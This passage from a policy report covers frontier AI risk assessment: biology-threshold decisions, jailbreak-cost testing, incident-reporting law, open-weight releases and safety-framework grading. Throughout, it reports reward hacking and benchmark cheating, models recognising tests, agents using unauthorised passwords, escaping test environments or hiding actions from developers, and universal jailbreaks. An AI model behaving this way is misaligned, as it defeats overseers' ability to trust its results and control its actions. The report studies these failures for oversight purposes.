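The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A company that updates its models every few months can't run an eight-week trial before each release. It could run shorter trials that record progress through the small steps of a task, which can reveal an effect even when almost nobody finishes the task. The participants would still need to resemble the attackers they represent.

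### A biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, for approved users. Before the release, the company had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes a model at the lower one, CB-1, as able to give meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a basic technical background. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company placed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 between the thresholds, but with growing doubt. It called the judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards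 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For the new model, part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios. One concerned viruses that infect bacteria and the other concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the findings from the system card. Some of them point towards the higher threshold:

- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.
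- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

Others point away from it:

- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research that was only loosely relevant, and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computer analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. It therefore decided that the model had not reached CB-2. This reasoning makes sense given how the company defines the threshold. Saving two or three weeks of reading helps, but a team without a rare expert mainly lacks that expert's judgement, and the model's judgement was still weak.

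The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the first two findings rely on people's guesses about how they would have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues' trial included a group that had no AI. This matters because, over the trial's eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Second, the teams ran into operational problems that Anthropic partly blamed on its products and tools, so teams with better tools might have got more out of the same model.

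Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and the company decides whether the improvement is enough without having said what result would cross the threshold. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' present failings, and doubts that these tests will reveal this in advance.

Repeating the exercise before every release would probably catch a sudden advance that came with a new model, such as one that raised the feasibility score from 3 to 8. It would be much less likely to catch an advance that came after release. If outsiders built a tool that made up for a model's poor judgement, a model that had already passed could become far more dangerous without any change to the model itself.

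MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the decision on the previous model, found that the decision rested mostly on exercises with human participants. These exercises are too slow to repeat whenever a new tool appears. Automated tests could run more often, but the newest one for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post about Mythos 5, proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds. Each would mark the removal of an obstacle that now stops people from making a weapon. This would address part of Mowshowitz's complaint, because the company would have to say beforehand which results should worry it. Choosing the levels would still take expert judgement, and publishing them in detail might help attackers learn which obstacles remain.

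Anthropic restricted the model even though it judged it to be below CB-2. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Organisations that need the full abilities can apply to a verification programme for access to Mythos. If that judgement is wrong, these measures reduce the harm, as long as they work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop in blocks can't confirm this, because either a more accurate filter or a weaker one could block fewer requests.

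### How much it costs to break a safeguard

A safeguard test can settle that question better than a count of blocked requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the nonprofit FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading models. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods of getting past a model's safeguards. A method counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological or cyber threats. The testers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and tried them all on each model.

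| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost of breaking a safeguard is a useful measure because it can go into a risk model. A safeguard that costs $58 to break will stop hardly any determined attackers, while one that costs $14,200 may stop an amateur but not a government. The figure for the two strongest models is only a lower limit because the search never succeeded.

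A safeguard may be vulnerable even if testers find no successful attack. If one random attack in 1,000 worked, 1,000 attempts would have about a 37 percent chance of all failing. The testers also used only known techniques, and they describe their standard as a minimum, so a safeguard could meet it and still be too weak.

Counting jailbreaks does not measure how much harm each could do. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft rating scale, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains. The scale covers cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: the ability it adds, the range of attacks it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Added ability counts most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if it offers attackers nothing beyond what other tools already provide.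 The same jailbreak could therefore score lower in a later year because other tools had improved. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Measuring what a model tends to do

Testers measure a propensity by putting a model in the same kind of situation many times and counting how often it does the wrong thing.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent. The rate was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

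Gray Swan thinks cheating on small tasks points to larger problems where more is at stake, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It also argues that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents are tempted to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities, and one that cheats 4.1 percent of the time is almost certain to do so.

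These rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. If all 25 count equally, adding one in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated would raise its rate from 0.8 to 4.6 percent, worse than the two Claude models' present score. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11 percent on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the best result on CheatBench, but nearly three times the rate Gray Swan found for the same model. Grok and Gemini models did far worse in both tests, so this broad contrast is more dependable than any single percentage.

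Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. A developer should therefore measure cheating with the instructions that customers will use. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scores the result. Thaman also varied the length of the work by linking tasks into longer chains, which brings the test closer to the long jobs that people now give to agents.

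### Why test results may not carry over to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, warned of an "evaluation gap," in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict what a model will do once people use it.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The count can include only suspicions that a model puts into words.

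A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem when measuring propensity than when measuring capability. A model that writes working attack code has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test, but good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's weakened test environment, the share of scenarios in which a model used files or passwords from outside fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may have noticed more often that it was in a test. Anthropic also draws on external tests, studies of the model's internal workings and records of its staff's work with the model, which are especially useful here because they come from real work.

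Loopholes in a test can make a model look more capable than it is. METR reported in June 2025 that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models correctly identified this as something the user did not want. NIST, the American standards agency, has since advised evaluators to consider such loopholes when they design tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for loopholes, based on eight types of flaw that have repeatedly let models pass a benchmark without doing the task. Testers can also read the record of each success before they count it, although this takes far longer than automatic scoring.

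Other tests stop being informative because models have become too good at them. Mowshowitz describes one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models now score close to the maximum. Developers can no longer use such a test to measure how much better a new model is, or use a low score to rule out a danger. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39 percent, but some of the tasks have no solution, so the highest possible score is below 100 percent. If only 400 were solvable, the model would already have solved 85 percent of them.

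Even a genuine score on a hard test may only weakly predict harm. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models from developers whose systems were already beating experts on biology benchmarks didn't significantly raise novices' success in the laboratory. Experts wrote the questions in those benchmarks in technical language that a novice wouldn't know to use. Benchmarks could also understate the risk from a skilled team, because specialists can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and build tools that no tester had thought of.

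## Monitoring and reassessing a model after release

Test results describe how a model behaved under test conditions. After release those conditions change, often without any change to the model. The developer or a customer may connect it to email, a web browser or a payment system, or give it more computing time for each answer. It also reaches new users, some of whom have aims that no tester considered.

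Attackers also learn from each other. The costs FAR.AI measured for finding a universal jailbreak apply only to the first person who finds it. If that person posts the method on a forum, everyone else can use it at almost no cost.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The new version may keep the old name but have different abilities or weaker safeguards, so the original test results may no longer apply to it.

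Heavy use also reveals failures that tests miss. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of showing the problem. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

### When to assess again

Under the EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. The Code gives these examples:

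- A condition that the provider named in advance as one that would defeat its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
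- New evidence, such as a better testing method, suggests that the earlier assessment was wrong.

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full assessment before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the current model is no riskier than one that has already passed. They review their whole safety framework at least once a year.

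The first trigger on the list depends on how specifically the provider writes its conditions. A condition such as "if circumstances change significantly" would let staff explain away almost anything. If Anthropic had written "if an outside tool raises the model's feasibility score above 5 out of 10", it would have committed itself before seeing the result, which would have addressed part of Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2.

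The word "materially" can also let gradual changes go unassessed. If ten updates each raise a model's success rate at some attack by 3 percent of its previous value, no single update looks important, but together they raise the rate by 34 percent. A developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the previous version.

American state law lets companies set their own triggers for reassessment. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe what would lead the company to update it, and how the company decides that a modified model differs enough to need a new transparency report. A company could comply even if its trigger is rarely met. Anthropic voluntarily publishes risk reports more often than the state requires it to publish anything on a schedule.

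A trigger also works only if somebody notices the change. The Code suggests that providers collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, keep privacy-preserving logs, and search forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. A provider that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model there, but it sees much less of what happens inside other companies' products. For example, it may see a request for a piece of software but not learn that the customer then ran it on a hospital network.

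### Which incidents developers must report

The EU and the American states start from different definitions. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
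- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including when an intruder or the model itself copies the model's weights out of secure storage.

California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident" instead. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definition, which covers:

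- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

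| Instrument | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
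| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

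These duties apply to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. But in New York, only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. In Illinois, incident reporting starts a year before the duty to publish a framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives January 2027 as the law's general starting date, and the section on incidents sets no later date.

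The reporting deadlines run from different moments. Under the Code, the period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. In California, it starts when the incident is discovered. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

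The Code calls for more detail than the states do. A first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, but notes that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

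Providers have little guidance on whether to report borderline incidents. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that it applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to the separate duty on providers of the most advanced models.

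### One incident under all the rules

Suppose a software company builds a maintenance agent on a frontier model and sells it to an electricity supplier. The model's developer has signed the Code, and all three state laws are in force and apply to the model. While trying to clear a fault, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, enters the supplier's control network and cuts power to 40,000 homes for six hours. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $30 million.

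In the EU, the developer would probably have to report within five days, because the agent broke into a network. The two-day deadline for infrastructure might not apply, because the supplier restored the power, so the disruption wasn't irreversible. A developer that hadn't signed the Code would have to rely on the Act's four outcomes. It would need to decide whether $30 million counts as "serious harm to property", and could argue that a break-in without such harm isn't reportable.

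None of the three American states would require a report. Nobody stole the weights, the damage is far below $1 billion, the loss of control injured no one, and the agent did not deceive its developer. Small changes to the story give very different results:

| What happens | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cuts the power and nobody is hurt | Probably 5 days | No report | No report |
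| An engineer stops the agent just before it enters the network | No separate report | No report | No report |
| The outage injures a patient who depends on a home ventilator | Probably 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A criminal directs the model to cause the outage, and the patient dies | Probably 5 days | No report | No report |
| The agent hides its actions from the developer and nobody is hurt | Probably 5 days | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

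The case with the criminal is the most troubling. Someone died, but the model did what its user wanted, so there was no loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The case with the injured patient also depends on a regulator accepting that the agent was out of control, and none of the state laws defines "loss of control".

New York's original act might have covered the near miss. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act's "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own in ways a user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment that aligned the act with California's law removed this category. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it eliminated most early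 warnings.

In the EU, the regulator may still learn of a near miss indirectly, through an update to the provider's report on the model. The provider has to make this update only if it judges that the near miss materially undermined its safety case, and it then has a "reasonable" time to complete it. The AI Office must receive the update within five business days of its approval.

These deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If the electricity supplier blames a faulty switch for ten days, and the software company takes another 20 to trace the fault and tell the developer, the Code's five-day deadline falls on day 35. With the same 30-day delay in the case of the injured patient, New York's deadline would fall on day 33 and California's on day 45.

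### What incident records can show

Public databases show that particular kinds of harm occur and let investigators study how, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. The incident count in the OECD's media-based monitor rose by 70 percent from 2024 to 2025. This could be because AI became more dangerous, people used it 70 percent more, or journalists took more interest. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know how much people used each system and what share of incidents the press reported. Companies hold most of the usage figures, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the share reported.

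The press also covers some harms more than others. A chatbot's bizarre answer makes a good story, but a company that loses money to AI-assisted fraud may prefer not to disclose it. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

In 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found that this and similar databases covered only tangible harm from deployed systems, left out near misses and vulnerabilities, and contained comparatively little on large-scale risks.

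This omission matters most for rare disasters. Suppose ten near misses of a certain kind happen each year, and one in 100 such events becomes a disaster. After five years, a register of disasters would have about a 60 percent chance of being empty, and a regulator might conclude that the danger was imaginary. A register of near misses would have about 50 entries, enough to show which safeguards keep failing.

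Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses, along with other information on risks and safeguards, to governments, independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contribute would receive other developers' reports, so a company couldn't benefit from its rivals' openness while hiding its own failures. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments.

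A rule for reporting near misses could cover events in which every automated safeguard failed and only a person's intervention or luck prevented serious harm, as when the engineer stops the maintenance agent. This would be more practical than a duty to report every near miss, which would be unworkable. If each of the thousands of actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocked in August counted, a regulator would learn little from so many reports.

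For now, the public often depends on companies to volunteer such information. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that model makers themselves disclosed the incidents in which agents left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI described its own case, the break-in at Hugging Face, as a "warning shot". These disclosures are valuable, but the public can't tell from them how many similar incidents other companies kept private.

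Official reports won't fill this gap quickly. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A summary that covers two or three incidents a year may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the companies. Reporting is also limited elsewhere, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's country ratings showed.

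Security agencies can see attacks that newspapers and AI companies never hear about. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

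In Murray and colleagues' risk model, this is mainly evidence of more attackers and more attempts, not greater damage per successful attack. It doesn't show how large the increase is or how much of it is due to AI, but it suggests that an assessor who tests only for new kinds of attack will miss a change that is already happening. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, so many of them would not appear under their own names in any developer's records.

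### Who is responsible after release

The power cut in the example had several causes. The developer released a model that would use a password without permission. The software company let the agent read old files, and the electricity supplier connected the agent to a control network. Each could plausibly blame the other two. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

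The AI Act divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the "deployer" that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the differences in what these parties know, and that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve fragmented responsibility. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, which is a poor assumption for an agent that acquires new tools.

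Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would divide responsibility according to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. In the example, this would work roughly as follows:

| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know | What it should do after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's behaviour and general safeguards | Test results and patterns across many customers | Correct the model and warn other customers |
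| Application builder | The agent's tools, permissions and instructions | A record of each action | Preserve the records and remove unsafe permissions |
| Electricity supplier | Where the agent runs and who supervises it | The damage, usually before anyone else | Shut off the agent and alert the other two |

Current law doesn't match this division. The state laws require only the developer to report, although the developer is likely to be the last to find out. In the EU, an application builder has its own duty to report only if its system is high-risk, and the rules for those systems have been postponed and don't apply yet.

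A developer could close part of the gap by contract, for example by making customers report serious malfunctions within a day as a condition of access. But a customer's report may start a legal deadline, which gives the developer a reason not to require one. The Code counters this incentive by requiring signatories to tell customers and users about direct reporting channels, and to look for incidents in police reports, the media, research papers and social media. A regulator could go further by requiring application builders that sell to hospitals, banks or power companies to report to the developer and the authorities at the same time.

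### Open-weight models

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies, cut off a user who breaks the rules, or fix flaws in those copies. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model, new downloads from official sources would stop, but existing copies would keep working. Users can also fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals.

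Many of the duties described above therefore become less effective. Under the California law, releasing a model for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time of release. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little extra training probably wouldn't become a frontier developer, because that status depends on using more than 10^26 operations. The original developer would still have to report a critical safety incident involving the model, but might never learn of it.

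The Code tells providers to choose safeguards that suit their method of release and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. It also offers a middle course in which the provider withholds the weights at first, gives vetted users access through its own servers, and widens access as it learns from monitoring.

The Code doesn't require a provider to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable in itself, since a thief could download the better model. But one company's decision to publish a model's weights can then lower the security that the Code requires of other companies, even if publishing them was a mistake.

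#### The case for stricter assessment

The best reason to demand more evidence before an open release is that the release can't be reversed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment has a 5 percent chance of having missed a flaw that would cause $10 million of damage a month. If the developer controls access and fixes the flaw after three months, the expected loss is 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million. If the weights are public and people use the model for three years, the expected loss is 5 percent of $360 million, or $18 million. That is twelve times as much, so it makes sense to spend more on avoiding the error.

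Testers of a closed model can plan to repeat their work in six months, when better tools exist, but those testing an open model have to allow for whatever people may build around it over several years. They should also test a version fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, since attackers will make one.

#### The case against

Open weights have benefits that stricter rules could reduce. Researchers can examine a model directly and repeat one another's experiments, and the Code accepts publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that control closed models, which matters if the Delphi panel was right to rank power centralization so high.

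A long assessment would burden universities and small companies most, and a developer in another country might publish a similar model anyway. Attackers can also use closed models by buying resold access. Delaying a new open model protects nobody if it gives criminals nothing they can't already get.

This is an argument from marginal risk, so it has the usual weakness that each open release changes the baseline for the next. The American state laws reflect only part of it, because their exclusion for publicly available information doesn't count other general-purpose AI models as a source. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk from the definition of catastrophic risk by pointing to a rival's open model.

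The two sides disagree less if the strictness of the assessment depends on what a release would add. A model that is clearly weaker than existing open models, even after fine-tuning and with good tools, needs only a light check. One that would be the first open model to give substantial help with a biological weapon deserves a much stricter assessment than the same model kept on a company's own servers, because the developer couldn't withdraw the weights if it later discovered a problem. For models in between, a period of restricted access lets the developer find ordinary failures while it can still fix them. It won't show what attackers could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer has to test for that separately before publishing the weights.

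## Grading company safety frameworks

Most of the tests and reviews described so far happen only if a developer decides in advance to do them. Developers record those decisions in their safety frameworks, which California now requires large developers to follow. A framework can sound careful but omit details that an assessment needs, such as how often to repeat a test or who can stop a release. Grading the text against a list of criteria is one way to find these omissions.

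### From a quotation to a score

Graders have to take their criteria from outside the company's framework, because almost any framework looks complete when measured against its own aims. For each criterion, they collect the relevant passages, give a score, and explain what the company would have to write to earn a higher score. The explanation helps the company improve its text and lets other readers challenge the score.

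SaferAI, the organisation behind the method of Campos and colleagues, graded twelve frameworks this way in December 2025. Its 65 criteria follow that method, including the risk tolerance and the paired indicators of danger and control. They cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent, where 0 means that the framework doesn't mention the subject and 10 means that it barely does. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

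One criterion is whether a company sets a numerical danger threshold for every risk. A company gets some credit for naming something measurable, even without a cut-off. A model reaches Amazon's weapons threshold if it gives "material uplift" beyond what public tools offer, enabling a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". SaferAI gave Amazon 25 percent because it explains that controlled trials can measure uplift but doesn't say how much is "material". Amazon could score higher by, for example, setting the threshold at the point where people with the model succeed twice as often as people without it.

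This criterion makes up 45 percent of the score for risk indicators, which makes up 30 percent of the score for putting a tolerance into practice. That score makes up 65 percent of one dimension, and the dimension makes up 25 percent of the total. The criterion therefore accounts for about 2.2 percent of the total (0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25). If Amazon's score on it rose from 25 to 75 percent, the company's overall score would rise by 1.1 points, from 18 to about 19.

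OpenAI also got 25 percent on this criterion, although its framework contains a number, the fivefold speed-up in AI research described earlier. The written reasons are therefore more informative than the percentage. A precise threshold can also be hard to apply, since even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. SaferAI acknowledges that it grades whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high.

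### The results for twelve companies

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
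| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing text on every criterion. SaferAI calculated it by taking the highest score on each criterion and applying the usual weights. Audits, for example, have two criteria that count equally. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50 percent, and G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit, at 90 percent. The ceiling for audits is therefore 70 percent, although no company scored above 57.5 percent on the two combined.

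A framework that combined the best text on each criterion would score three times the median, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. Even Cohere, which came last, has the clearest procedure for deciding which risks to address first. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text comes from a company outside the five that SaferAI considers leaders in capability, and such a company may find it easier to promise a demanding measure that its models are unlikely to trigger.

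The causes of the gap also differ by dimension. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company could adopt them now. In analysis and evaluation, even the ceiling is only 39 percent, perhaps partly because nobody has yet worked out good methods. Estimating cyber risk, for example, proved difficult.

### What the frameworks leave out

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, but its later version no longer emphasized them. Meta's framework has the best text on risks that emerge after release, including a way to add new categories.

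No company stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Meta scored highest on tolerances, at 22 percent, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. OpenAI specifies how severe a harm must be to count, but not what probability of that harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

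Plans to keep a model under control had a median score of 6 percent, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Anthropic promised to develop an argument that its more capable models are safe, and Google DeepMind said it was researching approaches. Neither made clear how capable a model could become before this work had to be finished. The research problem is unsolved, so a company can't honestly promise a particular solution, but it could promise not to pass a stated capability level until it has one.

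Many commitments also leave the company free not to act. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version it says only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but its third refers only to "historical rates". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Under the old wording, a similar finding at Google DeepMind would have given outsiders a clear reason to ask whether it had reached its threshold.

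Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to proceed with a model, but few let anyone independent challenge the decision. Only Anthropic has a clearly designated executive for this work, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Only G42 describes a dedicated risk committee of managers, and only OpenAI and Naver give a board committee a clear role in risk decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

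### The newer frameworks

Several companies have revised their frameworks since SaferAI graded them. The Future of Life Institute assessed newer versions in its summer 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. Safety frameworks are one of the index's six domains. The institute judges them on SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel of experts grades them. The index sets no fixed weights, so each expert decides what matters most, and the institute averages their grades.

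| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

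Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both assessments, but the graders disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead by a full grade in winter and a third of a grade in summer. SaferAI says this is because Google DeepMind often uses discretionary wording and SaferAI counts only explicit commitments, while other graders also consider research and the documents published with each model. That helps explain the companies' overall grades in the index, but it explains less of the difference in the table, because both graders judged frameworks on the same four dimensions. The panel's freedom to choose its own weights probably accounts for some of the rest.

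The institute's grades cover more than published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing safety commitments.

Reviewers still found few numerical thresholds and little independent authority in the newer frameworks. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI doesn't say who makes the decisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade still rose from C+ to B-, apparently because its framework was the most detailed and provided for outside reviews. The institute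 keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the retreat counted against Anthropic.

### Comparing the texts without scores

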